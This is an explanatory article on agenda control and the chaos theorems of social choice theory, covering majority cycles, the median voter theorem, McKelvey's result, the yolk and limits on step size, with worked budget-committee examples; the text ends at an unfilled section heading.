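# Agenda control and chaos theorems in sequences of pairwise choices

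## Majority votes taken two options at a time

Agenda control is the power to decide which options a group votes on and in what order. It matters wherever a group decides by a series of majority votes, as committees, public meetings and parliaments usually do. Economists and political scientists have studied it since the late 1940s. Their best-known results, the chaos theorems of the 1970s, show that when members vote honestly at every step, whoever sets the agenda can, under fairly general conditions, lead the group to almost any outcome.

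Majority voting causes no problems when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions: it treats all voters alike, it treats both options alike, any tie breaks as soon as one voter changes her vote, and an option never loses by gaining support. Miller's teaching survey *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) uses the theorem to explain why most people find a straight majority vote fair. May's result covers only two options. Groups with more options commonly split the problem into pairs and take one majority vote after another, hoping that the fairness of each vote will carry over to the whole sequence.

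Suppose that the number of voters is odd and that each of them ranks all the options without ties and always votes. Then for any two options x and y, either x beats y, meaning that more than half of the voters rank x above y, or y beats x. The majority relation specifies which option wins in each pair. A sincere voter considers only the two options on the table and votes for the one she ranks higher, while voters who work out where each vote will finally lead can vote differently.

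### Two ways to run the votes

The amendment procedure starts from a default, the option that stays in force if the proposal against it fails. The winner of each vote becomes the default and is put against the next proposal, and the winner of the last vote takes effect. Duncan Black, the Scottish economist who began the formal analysis of such voting in 1948, called this "ordinary committee procedure". The agenda is the list of options that come to a vote, in order. If one person, such as a committee chair or a party leader, chooses all the proposals, that person is the agenda setter.

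In the US Congress, a member moves a bill, another moves an amendment to it, and a third may move an amendment to the amendment. Once all the motions are in, members vote on the latest amendment first and finish with the bill, amended or not, against the status quo. Miller points out that the structure is still the same as in Black's committee, since every vote removes exactly one option and the survivor goes on to the next vote. Britain, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland also use the amendment procedure, according to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015).

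Most parliaments in continental Europe, including those of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, use the successive procedure. Members vote on one complete option at a time. If a majority accepts it, the process ends; otherwise, they move on to the next. Sincere voting is harder to define here because a voter is comparing one option with a whole set. Bredereck and colleagues assume that she accepts an option only if she prefers it to everything still to come. Miller mentions another reading, in which she accepts anything she prefers to the status quo. Late options have the advantage under the stricter reading, and early options under the looser one.

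A small example from Bredereck and colleagues shows that the two procedures can choose different winners. Voter 1 ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them B, A, C, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Option A beats B with the votes of 1 and 3, and beats C with the votes of 1 and 2, so it is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise vote. If the agenda order is A, B, C, then under the amendment procedure A defeats B, then defeats C, and wins. It would win in any other order too, because it never loses a pairwise vote. Under the successive procedure, only voter 1 prefers A to both of the others, so the group rejects A in the first round and then chooses B over C. A Condorcet winner is sure to win under the successive procedure only from one of the last two places on the agenda.

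The successive procedure is also easier to steer in a more general sense. Any option that can win under the amendment procedure with some agenda can also win under the successive procedure with a suitable agenda, a result that *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) credits to Black and to Miller. This assumes that voters are sincere and that the setter may put all the options, including the status quo, in any order.

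### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose voter 2 swaps her last two options, so that she ranks B, C, A, while the other two rankings stay the same. A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A because voters 2 and 3 both prefer it. This loop is called a majority cycle, and the example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. As Schwartz puts it in *Cycles and Social Choice*, the cycle makes any choice among the three unstable, because whatever the group picks, some of its members have the votes to replace it with an option they prefer.

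Each voter's own ranking is consistent. The loop arises because a different pair of voters forms the majority each time: 1 and 3 for A over B, 1 and 2 for B over C, and 2 and 3 for C over A. Under the amendment procedure, the order of the votes therefore determines the outcome. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The option introduced last always wins, so a setter who can hold back her favourite until the final vote needs no other influence over the group.

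The standard illustration comes from American politics in the 1950s. Adam Clayton Powell, who represented Harlem in the House, regularly moved to deny federal school aid to states with segregated schools. On Miller's account, Northern Democrats liked the aid bill best with Powell's amendment, then without it, and liked having no bill least. Southern Democrats preferred the plain bill, then no bill, then the amended one. Republicans preferred no bill, then the amended bill, then the plain one. No bloc had a majority alone. Northern Democrats and Republicans could carry the amendment, and Republicans and Southern Democrats could then defeat the amended bill, so federal aid failed. The plain bill would have beaten no bill with the votes of both Democratic wings, but that vote was never held. The political scientist William Riker considered the episode a genuine cycle. Gerry Mackie has since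 disputed many of Riker's examples.

Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle, leaving no unbeatable option. If a very large number of voters picked their rankings at random, the share would be about 8.8% with three options, about half with 11 and about 85% with 50. Miller treats these figures as a worst case, since random rankings represent an electorate whose opinions have no structure. Even a slight tendency for voters to line up along a common scale makes cycles much rarer.

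### Four options and an agenda setter

A slightly larger example shows what a setter can do with a loop. It comes from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, and Miller's survey contains the same set of rankings under other labels. Three voters choose among four options, w, x, y and z. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks them z, w, x, y. Voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w. Voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. The agenda setter, who has no vote, ranks them w, x, y, z. Four options make six possible pairs:

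| Pair | Winner | Voters for the winner | Voters against |
|---|---|---|---|
| y and z | y | 2, 3 | 1 |
| x and y | x | 1, 2 | 3 |
| w and x | w | 1, 3 | 2 |
| x and z | z | 1, 3 | 2 |
| w and y | y | 2, 3 | 1 |
| w and z | z | 1, 2, 3 | none |

Suppose the default is z, the setter's worst option, and voters are sincere. Every voter would reject w if the setter proposed it against z, so she first proposes y, which beats z with the votes of 2 and 3. She then proposes x, which beats y with the votes of 1 and 2, and finally w, which beats x with the votes of 1 and 3. The group has moved from the setter's worst option to her best along a majority path, a sequence in which each option beats the one before it.

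Every voter ranks the final result w below the starting point z. Voter 1 has gone from her first choice to her second, voter 2 from her third to her fourth, and voter 3 from her second to her third. Yet each of them voted with the majority in two of the three votes, and everyone voted for the option she preferred each time. A fourth vote, between w and z, would restore z. The agenda setter gets w because nobody else can call that vote.

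A setter who liked x best could use the same loop and stop after the second vote, and one who liked y best could stop after the first. Bredereck and colleagues show that, under either procedure, a setter who knows every voter's ranking can compute a winning agenda, if one exists, in a number of steps that grows only as a low power of the number of options.

For the successive procedure, their method builds the agenda from the back, starting with w in last place. It puts x before w because x cannot win a majority against w. It puts y before those two because only voter 3 ranks y above both. That leaves z for first place, and only voter 1 ranks z above all the rest. The group rejects z, rejects y, and chooses w over x.

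This agenda puts the status quo, z, first. The setter's position is much weaker when z comes last, after w, x and y, as it normally does when a parliament keeps the status quo after rejecting every bill. No sincere majority will accept w or x while z is still to come, so the best she can get is y.

### Options on a line

The four-option example lets voters rank the options in any order. The spatial model, which grew out of Black's work, restricts these rankings. It treats options as points in a space with one dimension for each issue. Each voter has an ideal point, the option she likes best, and likes other points less the farther they are from it. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of this assumption. In the weaker version, single-peaked preferences, a voter prefers the nearer of two points on the same side of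 her ideal point, but may prefer either of two points on opposite sides. In the stronger version, Euclidean preferences, she always prefers the nearer point, even when the two are on opposite sides.

Suppose first that there is one issue, such as the size of a budget, so the options lie on a line. Five committee members have ideal budgets of 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 million. The members at 10, 20 and 40 prefer the median, 40, to any larger budget, and the members at 40, 70 and 90 prefer it to any smaller one, so it always wins at least three of the five votes. This is an example of Black's median voter theorem, which holds that the median voter's ideal point beats every other point on the line if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. With an even number of voters, the two middle ideal points and everything between them are unbeaten, but there may be no single winner.

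Single-peaked preferences also rule out cycles. With such preferences, the options can be arranged on a line so that no voter ranks the middle of any three last. In Condorcet's example, each of the three options comes last for some voter, so no such arrangement exists. None exists for the four options w, x, y and z either, because w, x and y each come last for some voter.

The setter still has some power. If preferences are Euclidean, one budget beats another exactly when it is closer to the median. If the default is 70 and the setter wants 15, her proposal passes with the votes of the members at 10, 20 and 40, because 15 is 25 away from the median of 40 and 70 is 30 away. But the votes cannot cycle. Each successful proposal must be closer to 40 than the last, and once 40 itself is proposed, it passes and nothing can beat it. A setter whose ideal budget was 5 could not reach it from 70 by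 any sequence of sincere votes, because 5 is 35 away from the median.

Few real decisions involve a single scale. A member voting on a budget may care about both its size and its division between schools and roads. With two dimensions, different majorities can want to move the same proposal in different directions, and single-peaked preferences no longer guarantee an unbeatable point. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, offer the mean voter's ideal point as a substitute for the median. Under certain conditions on voters' preferences, that point cannot lose if a challenger needs 64% of the votes to replace it. Most committees and parliaments require little more than half. The question under simple majority rule, when a setter can change several things in one proposal, is what replaces the median, and how far voting can move from the centre of opinion if nothing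 does.

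## Why a chain of majority votes can reach almost any outcome

With two or more issues, there is usually no equivalent of the median. Unless the voters' ideal points balance exactly around one point, every option loses to some other option, and a chain of majority votes connects any option to any other. McKelvey (1976) proved this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* for voters who always prefer whichever of two options is nearer to their ideal point.

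The four-option example already shows the mechanism. The setter led the group from z to y to x to w, which all three voters ranked below z. She could do this because the four available options happened to contain the loop she needed. In the spatial model, any mixture of the issues counts as an option, so she can write proposals that form a loop.

The proof is easiest to follow with an odd number of voters, Euclidean preferences and two issues, so that options are points on a plane.

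### Median lines and mirror images

On a single issue, no more than half of the voters lie on either side of the median. On a plane, the equivalent is a median line, which has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, not counting points on the line itself. With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one median line in every direction, and it passes through at least one ideal point.

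Suppose three voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.732), the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. Each side of the triangle is a median line, because two ideal points lie on it and only one lies off it. Any line that passes through one corner and separates the other two is also a median line. A line that misses all three corners has at least two of them on one side, so it is not a median line.

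Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) base their analysis in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* on a rule about reflections. If a median line M does not pass through a point x, and x′ is the mirror image of x across M, then every point strictly between x and x′ beats x.

To see why, let y be one of those points. A voter prefers y to x if her ideal point lies on y's side of the line halfway between them. This line is parallel to M and, because y lies short of x′, closer to x than M is. Every voter on M or beyond it is therefore on y's side. These voters are a majority, because fewer than half of all voters lie on x's side of M, so y wins. If y is at x′, the halfway line coincides with M, so the voters on M become indifferent and the majority can disappear. If y is beyond x′, x wins.

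In the triangle, the centre is (1, 0.577) and its mirror image through the bottom side is (1, −0.577). The point (1, −0.5) lies between them. It is 1.118 from the voters at (0, 0) and (2, 0), who are each 1.155 from the centre, so it beats the centre by two votes to one.

Along any one straight line, majority voting still works as it does for a single budget figure, and the median position beats every other point on the line. The difficulty arises because an option can move along many lines. From the centre of the triangle, one pair of voters would move the option down, another pair up and to the right, and the remaining pair up and to the left. Miller shows that two majorities never favour moving a point in exactly opposite directions, but majorities can still favour enough different directions that every point loses to some other point.

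### When a point is unbeatable

A point is stable, meaning that no other point beats it, if and only if every median line passes through it. If some median line misses x, then by the reflection rule x loses to the points between it and its mirror image in that line. Now suppose every median line passes through x, and let y be any other point. The median line perpendicular to the line from x to y passes through x. The voters on that median line or on the far side of it from y form a majority, and they all prefer x to y. Feld and colleagues credit the theorem to Plott in 1967, to Davis, DeGroot and Hinich in 1972, and to Hoyer and Mayer in 1974.

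Charles Plott worked out when one point x beats every other in a majority vote. One voter's ideal point is at x, and the others form pairs whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of x along a straight line through it. Their distances from x do not matter. Five voters at (0, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −5) satisfy this condition, so (0, 0) beats every other point. Davis, DeGroot and Hinich showed that the majority then ranks any two options as the central voter does, preferring the one closer to (0, 0). Cycles therefore cannot occur, and an agenda setter is as constrained as she would be if all the options lay on a single line.

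If one voter moves from (3, 0) to (3, 1), she and the voter at (−1, 0) are no longer directly opposite each other across (0, 0). The point (−0.05, 0.2) now beats (0, 0) with their two votes and that of the voter at (0, 2). No other point is unbeaten either, because the horizontal and vertical median lines still cross only at (0, 0). Any shift off the horizontal axis, however small, would have the same effect.

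Because of this fragility, Miller calls an unbeaten point in two dimensions extremely unlikely. He does mention a looser case, which Enelow and Hinich identified in 1983. If two or more voters share the ideal point x, then x is unbeaten even without exact pairs, as long as every line through x has fewer than half of the voters on each side.

The problem can persist even with a very large number of voters. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, replaced the list of voters with a continuous distribution. They found that a point is unbeaten if and only if, for every cone of directions leading out from it, the share of voters who would most like to move the option in a direction inside the cone equals the share who would most like to move it in a direction inside the opposite cone. A perfectly symmetrical electorate meets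 this condition, but a slightly lopsided one generally does not.

### Four votes that leave everyone worse off

Suppose the triangle represents the preferences of three committee members setting a budget. The horizontal axis is the change in spending on schools since last year, in millions, and the vertical axis is the change in spending on roads. Voter 1, at (0, 0), wants no change. Voter 2, at (2, 0), wants 2 million more for schools. Voter 3, at (1, 1.732), wants 1 million more for schools and about 1.7 million more for roads. None of them wants to cut either budget. The default is the centre of the triangle, (1, 0.577), which raises both budgets.

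An agenda setter who wants cuts can reflect the default through one side of the triangle after another:

- through the side joining voters 1 and 2, from (1, 0.577) to (1, −0.577);
- through the side joining voters 2 and 3, to (3, 0.577);
- through the side joining voters 1 and 3, to (−1, 2.887);
- through the side joining voters 1 and 2 again, to (−1, −2.887).

The distance from the centre grows from 0 to 1.15, 2.0, 3.06 and 4.0. At an exact mirror image the two voters on the reflecting side would be indifferent, so the setter stops each proposal 0.01 short. Each voter then stands at these distances from the option in force:

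| Option in force | Position | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | (1.00, 0.58) | 1.155 | 1.155 | 1.155 | – |
| After vote 1 | (1.00, −0.57) | 1.150 | 1.150 | 2.299 | 1, 2 |
| After vote 2 | (2.98, 0.58) | 3.038 | 1.140 | 2.294 | 2, 3 |
| After vote 3 | (−0.98, 2.87) | 3.030 | 4.137 | 2.284 | 1, 3 |
| After vote 4 | (−0.98, −2.86) | 3.021 | 4.130 | 4.999 | 1, 2 |

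Every proposal passes by two votes to one. The committee ends up cutting about 1 million from schools and nearly 2.9 million from roads, although none of its members wanted a cut to either. The final budget is 2.6 times as far from voter 1's ideal as the starting budget was, 3.6 times as far from voter 2's, and 4.3 times as far from voter 3's.

Each vote moves the outcome between 0.005 and 0.010 closer to the two winners' ideal points and between 1.1 and 3.0 farther from the loser's. A majority vote counts how many people gain and ignores how much anyone gains or loses. Since the loser changes from vote to vote, every member ends up with at least one large loss and a few tiny gains. Voter 1 won three of the four votes, which brought the outcome closer to her ideal point by a total of about 0.02, but the vote she lost moved it 1.9 farther away.

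### Why the drift never runs out

The same method works for any odd number of voters, provided that no point is unbeaten. The median lines then do not all meet at one point. Because the number of voters is odd, no two median lines are parallel, so some three of them form a triangle. Let c be the centre of the circle inscribed in that triangle and r its radius.

From any point x, the setter chooses a side of the triangle such that x and c lie on the same side of the line through it. If x is a distance s from that line, reflecting x through it adds 4rs to the squared distance from c. In the budget example, r is 0.577. The first reflection has s = 0.577 and adds 1.33, and the second has s = 1.155 and adds 2.67. The squared distance is then 4, so the distance from c is 2.

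The steps cannot shrink toward zero, because some side always has s at least as large as r. If the distances from x to the three sides are weighted by the sides' lengths, and a distance counts as negative when x lies across that side from c, their average is r wherever x is. At least one of the distances must therefore be r or more. The setter can add 4r² to the squared distance from c in every vote, or slightly less because she stops short of the mirror image. With enough votes, she can move the outcome as far from c as she likes.

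One more vote moves the option in force to the agenda setter's target t. Let R be the distance from c to the farthest ideal point. Once the option in force is more than 2R farther from c than t is, every voter's ideal point is closer to t than to that option, so t wins unanimously. A sequence of majority votes can therefore lead from any starting point to any chosen point by first moving far from all the ideal points.

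In the budget example, every point less than 1.65 from the centre would now pass by three votes to none. That includes the original default, so a fifth round could complete a cycle. It also includes (0, 1.7), which gives nothing extra to schools and 1.7 million to roads, and which would have lost to the default by two votes to one. A setter who wanted that budget could reach it in two rounds without going so far out. She would first propose a point just short of (2, 1.155), which voters 2 and 3 would approve, and then (0, 1.7), which voters 1 and 3 would approve.

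McKelvey's proof was constructive too. In *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir of his former colleague, Palfrey describes the proof as containing a recipe that a clever agenda setter could follow.

### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

McKelvey's 1976 theorem covers Euclidean preferences in a space of two or more dimensions. If every point loses a majority vote to some other point, then a finite sequence of majority votes leads from any point a to any point b, whichever of the two would win a direct vote. This holds even when b is Pareto-dominated, which means that some other option is better for at least one voter and worse for none. The committee's final budget is an example of a Pareto-dominated outcome.

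Assuming that voters judge options only by their distance from an ideal point is restrictive. It implies, for example, that a voter cares equally about an extra million for schools and an extra million for roads. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, replaced this assumption with two much weaker conditions. First, each voter's utility must be continuous, so that a tiny change in an option never causes a sudden jump in how much she likes it. Second, no two voters may rank all the options the same way throughout any region, however small.

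Under these conditions, virtually all points belong to a single cycle. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions on the boundary of the cycle. The result also holds for any other voting rule under which one camp has the power to decide however the voters split in two. Weighted voting with an odd total number of votes is such a rule.

McKelvey also pointed out a problem with one natural way to define a group's choice when there is no Condorcet winner, which is to keep only the options that can reach every other option by a majority path. If virtually every option can do so, this method rules out almost nothing.

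Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem concerns when a group can move along an unbroken path with a majority in favour of each small step. He assumed that utility functions are differentiable, which means smooth as well as continuous. In 1995, Jeffrey Banks corrected mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs.

Writers often merge the two results into one "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem", but Miller objects because the paths behave differently. In the triangle, voters 1 and 2 welcome any small move down from the centre until the option reaches the side that joins them. Any further move down takes it away from both, so a continuous path stops there, whereas McKelvey's setter jumps across the line. According to Miller, continuous paths in two dimensions stay essentially inside the Pareto set, the options that no other option Pareto-dominates. With three voters, that set is the triangle itself, so no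 continuous path could take the committee to its final budget. Feld and colleagues point out that Schofield's later results, from 1986, show a significant difference between two dimensions and more than two.

### What the agenda setter needs

Feld and colleagues list five limitations to the idea that an agenda setter is all-powerful, and say that McKelvey recognised most of them in 1976 but did not explore them.

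The setter must know every voter's preferences. The first proposal in the budget example wins because voters 1 and 2 are barely closer to it than to the default. If voter 1's ideal point were (0, 0.01) instead of (0, 0), she would vote against it and it would fail. A setter who is unsure of the ideal points can leave wider margins, but each vote then moves the outcome a shorter distance outward.

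Voters must also act on very small differences. Suppose each member kept the default unless a proposal was at least 0.1 closer to her ideal point. Four votes on suitably adjusted proposals would still take the committee about 3.5 from the centre, compared with 4.0 without this threshold. But if each member required an improvement of 0.16, which is 8% of the distance between any two members, no proposal could defeat the centre. Any two members are 2 apart, so no proposal can be less than 1 from both of them. Since they start 1.155 away, no proposal can bring both more than 0.155 closer.

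The votes must also be sincere. Feld and colleagues argue that voters have no real alternative to voting sincerely if the setter reveals each proposal only after the previous vote. If she announces the whole agenda in advance, they can work out where each vote leads and may vote differently, which changes what she can obtain. Ali and colleagues treat McKelvey's conclusion as dependent on non-strategic voting. Sincere voting also rules out deals. Any two committee members could have protected the default by agreeing at the outset to reject every proposal.

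The setter also needs control over the order, and in particular the default must enter the voting first. Parliaments in the English-speaking tradition normally put it last, so any other outcome has to beat it in a direct vote, whatever happened earlier. In the budget example, putting the default last would keep the outcome within 1.155 of the centre.

Finally, there must be no limit on the number of proposals or on how far each one departs from the option in force. The four proposals move the budget by about 1.1, 2.3, 4.6 and 5.7, though the members' preferred budgets are only 2 apart. The last one turns a 2.9 million increase for roads into a 2.9 million cut. The number of votes needed to move outward depends on the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A small yolk can make the path impractically long.

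### Why the theorems do not predict disorder

The chaos theorems, which are unrelated to chaotic systems in physics, establish that a path of majority votes exists between two points. They do not describe how any particular group will behave, and someone must still propose every option along the path.

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, reported that some authors took the claim that "anything can happen" to rule out a science of politics, while others were more optimistic. Miller considers the talk of chaos exaggerated and observes that actual political decisions appear to be quite predictable and stable.

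The budget example suggests one reason. As in the four-option example, a unanimous vote would restore the default if anyone but the setter could call it. Feld and colleagues therefore conclude that the theorems matter most where a single agent controls the agenda without competition. They point to McKelvey's later 1986 work, in which several processes with competing agents led to generally central outcomes.

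Open motions would not give the committee a stable budget, since every budget would still lose to some other one. Members could keep replacing one moderate compromise with another for as long as they were willing to vote. But the committee would have no reason to move far from what its members want, and if it did, they could vote unanimously to return.

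## How many votes it takes when each change must be small

The agenda setter in the budget example needed only four votes to move the committee almost 4 million from where it started, but her last two proposals were such large changes that members might refuse to consider them. If every change has to be modest, she needs more votes. The number of extra votes depends on how close the committee comes to having an unbeatable option.

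### The yolk

The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre, c, is a kind of median for the whole group. Its radius, r, is zero if nothing beats c, and otherwise measures how far the group is from having an unbeatable option. John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel introduced the idea in 1984, and McKelvey later named it. In the budget example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, so c is the original default and r is 0.577 million.

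Feld and colleagues show that any option beats every option more than 2r farther from c than it is. This follows from the reflection rule, because every median line passes within r of c. The setter therefore gets farthest out by jumping straight across the centre. If the default is at distance d from c, the far edge of the yolk is d + r from the default. The default's mirror image in a median line at that edge is another d + r beyond the line, at distance d + 2r from c.

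One vote can therefore take the outcome from distance d to at most d + 2r, and k votes can take it to at most d + 2kr. Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, use this to show that moving the outcome h farther out takes at least h/(2r) votes. In the budget example 2r is 1.155, so three votes starting from the centre could move the outcome no farther than 3.46. The setter's final outcome was 3.97 from the centre, so reaching it took at least four votes.

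Some points within these distances take more votes to reach than the formula suggests. Feld and colleagues note that with three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, getting from the centre to a point just under 4r away takes at least three votes, although the formula would allow two.

When the yolk is smaller, the setter must hold more votes to get equally far out. Grofman and Feld give the example of nine voters whose ideal points are evenly spaced around a circle. The yolk's radius is then about 17% of the circle's, compared with 50% for three voters. If the budget committee had nine members with ideal points evenly spaced around the circle that passes through its current three, r would be 0.20 million, and the setter would need at least ten votes to get as far out as she did in four.

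### Inward in two votes

Moving toward the centre is much easier. From any default outside the yolk, the setter can reach some point inside it in one vote. If the default is more than 2r from c, she can reach c itself in one vote.

She can reach any point closer to c than the default in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk. Feld and colleagues prove this using covering. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. They show that an option can cover only options farther from c than itself, so the default cannot cover a closer target. If the target does not beat the default, some third option must beat the default and lose to the target. The setter proposes the third option and then the target.

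Suppose the committee's default is (1, −0.57), the budget it had after the setter's first vote. The setter now wants (1, 1.6), which is slightly closer to the centre. A direct vote fails because voters 1 and 2 prefer the default. If she first proposes (2.5, 0.5), voters 2 and 3 approve it, and voters 1 and 3 then approve (1, 1.6).

These results assume an odd number of voters. With an even number, an unbeaten point is more common, but it may tie with some other options rather than beat them. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, study groups of four or more voters with exactly one unbeaten point, in the interior of the space. They prove that a finite sequence of sincere majority votes leads to that point from any starting policy.

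### A limit on the size of each change

A group can restrain the setter by refusing any proposal too far from the current default, a rule that Feld and colleagues call an incrementalism constraint. The constraint barely affects inward movement, since each step can still head straight for the centre. It limits outward movement much more, because large outward gains come from jumping across the yolk.

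Their numerical example has a yolk of radius 1 and a step limit of 6:

| Distance from centre before the vote | Farthest after one vote, no step limit | Farthest after one vote, steps of at most 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.58 |
| 15 | 17 | 15.40 |
| 30 | 32 | 30.20 |

At distance 2 the limit makes no difference, because the longest useful move is exactly 6. At distance 10 it cuts the setter's maximum gain from 2 to 0.58, and at distance 30 to 0.20.

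A default far from the centre can lose only to proposals that point toward the centre or almost sideways. At distance 10, a proposal that points more than about 6 degrees outward of sideways cannot pass, and at distance 30 the limit is about 2 degrees. A short sideways step hardly changes the distance from the centre, so moving far outward in small steps takes many votes.

The figures in the table follow a general rule. The rule is a derivation from a theorem that Feld and colleagues use, which they credit to Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel, and their paper does not state it as a formula. Let s be the length of the step from the default to the proposal, and let θ be the angle between the direction of the step and the direction of c. According to the theorem, the proposal can pass only if s is no more than 2d cos θ + 2r. By the law of cosines, the squared distance from c after the vote is

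D² = d² + s² − 2ds cos θ.

Since the theorem requires 2d cos θ to be at least s − 2r,

D² ≤ d² + s² − s(s − 2r) = d² + 2rs.

A step of length s therefore adds at most 2rs to the squared distance from the centre. If no step may be longer than s, moving from distance d to distance D takes at least (D² − d²)/(2rs) votes. For example, with r = 1, a step of 6 from distance 10 raises the squared distance from 100 to at most 112, so the new distance is at most about 10.58. *Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"* (Feld and Grofman, 1996) also gives a minimum number of votes that grows with the difference between the two squared distances.

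Suppose the setter wants to move the outcome from distance 10 to distance 30, again with r = 1. Without a step limit, she needs at least 10 votes. With a step limit of 6, she needs at least 67 votes (800/12, rounded up). With a limit of 3 she needs at least 134, and with a limit of 1 at least 400.

Whatever their size, the steps must add up to at least 400 units of movement. A setter with no limit on step size can cover that in ten large steps, while one who can move only 1 unit at a time needs 400 votes. Halving the permitted step thus doubles the minimum number of votes. The formula doesn't rule out any destination, but the setter's progress per vote shrinks as she moves outward. From the centre, with r = 1 and a step limit of 6, she can get no farther than about 35 in a hundred votes and about 346 in ten thousand.

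### Two issues and more than two

The formula gives the fewest votes that could be enough. Whether a setter can keep moving outward in small steps depends on how many issues are open.

Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, worked out how many issues a group needs before continuous paths can join any two points, for almost all combinations of smooth preferences. With an odd number of voters, four or more issues are enough. With three issues, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and a path joins any two points in the same region. With an even number of voters, the first result needs five or more issues, and the second holds with four.

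When enough issues are open, even an extremely tight limit on the size of each change does not keep the outcome near the centre, because the agenda setter can divide a continuous path into as many small votes as the limit requires.

A step limit offers much more protection with two issues, where continuous paths stay essentially inside the Pareto set. Feld and colleagues suspected, but did not try to prove, that any step limit in this case eventually blocks all outward movement. They expected no such barrier with three or more issues.

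A calculation for the budget example suggests that the drift slows almost to a stop but never ends. Suppose no proposal may change the budget by more than 1 million, and the current budget is at (12, 0), about 11 million from the centre. The setter can move it around the triangle, with two of the three members approving each step. If the steps were infinitely small, a full circuit would bring the budget back exactly to where it started. With steps of 1 million, the setter can cut across a few corners and finish slightly farther out, at about (12.006, 0), after about 70 votes. As the budget moves outward, the circuits get longer and the gain from each one gets smaller.

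This works only if members approve proposals that are almost exactly as good for them as the default. If the deciding voter in each round insisted on getting even 0.0001 million closer to her ideal, the circuit would end no farther out than it began.

In *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, Tovey (1992) proves a result about such resistance for any number of voters and issues. Suppose each voter rejects a proposal unless it is closer to her ideal point than the default by more than some threshold. If the threshold is greater than r, no proposal can defeat c. If it is greater than 2r, cycles are impossible, and every successful proposal brings the outcome closer to c by at least the threshold minus 2r. With r = 1 and a threshold of 3, any sequence that starts 30 from c must stop within 29 votes.

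Much smaller thresholds can be enough in practice, such as the 0.16 million that protected the centre in the budget example. A step of length s cannot bring anyone more than s closer to her ideal, so if the threshold is as large as the step limit, no proposal can pass, even one that would move a bad policy toward the centre.

Feld and Grofman consider the opposite rule, under which voters ignore proposals that are too similar to the default. If the minimum step is longer than 2r, some options around c become unbeatable, because voters would ignore every option that could defeat them. In the budget example, a minimum step of 1.2 million would make the centre unbeatable, because every proposal that beats it is less than 1.155 million away. But the rule does little to prevent cycles farther out. For three voters at the corners of a triangle, Tovey constructs a cycle of three options that can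 be arbitrarily far apart.

### How large the yolk is

All the limits on outward movement depend on r, so they are strongest when the yolk is small compared with the spread of opinion. *Centripetal forces in spatial voting* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1988) shows that with two issues the yolk's radius is at most half that of any circle containing all the ideal points. The budget triangle reaches this maximum, so it is the most favourable case for an agenda setter. The paper also shows that fewer than a quarter of the ideal points can lie inside the yolk. Adding two voters cannot enlarge the yolk if the line between their ideal points crosses it.

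In practice, the yolk usually shrinks as the group grows. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) compares several simulations, including earlier ones by David Koehler and Simon Hug, who drew ideal points at random from a square with sides of length 10. The table gives the yolk's average radius for different numbers of voters. The last two columns apply the formulas to a setter who wants to move the outcome from the middle of the square to a corner, 7.07 away, assuming the yolk is centred in the middle.

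| Voters | Average yolk radius | Minimum votes, no step limit | Minimum votes, steps of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 | 6 | 38 |
| 75 | 0.44 | 9 | 57 |
| 701 to 1,001 | 0.175 | 21 | 143 |
| 2,001 (one sample) | 0.10 | 36 | 250 |

A committee of 25 is therefore much easier to steer than an assembly of several hundred, even if both have the same range of opinions. For very small groups, the averages are less informative because the yolk varies a lot from one sample to the next.

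The yolk is difficult to compute exactly, and a common shortcut uses only the median lines that pass through two or more ideal points. This can underestimate the yolk's radius. Hu and Bailey (2024), in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting*, prove that for an odd number of voters and two issues, the true radius is at most twice the estimate. A minimum number of votes based on the shortcut could therefore be up to twice as high as it should be.

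A large population does not guarantee a small yolk either. Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proves that the yolk of a random sample shrinks to zero as the sample grows if the distribution of opinion is perfectly balanced around a centre, as it is in the square. If the distribution is unbalanced, the yolk generally does not shrink to zero. For example, if a million voters were divided equally among the committee's three ideal budgets, r would still be 0.577 million. Parties whose members always vote together can have the same effect, since an assembly with three equal blocs behaves like a committee of three.

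### If voters do not judge by distance

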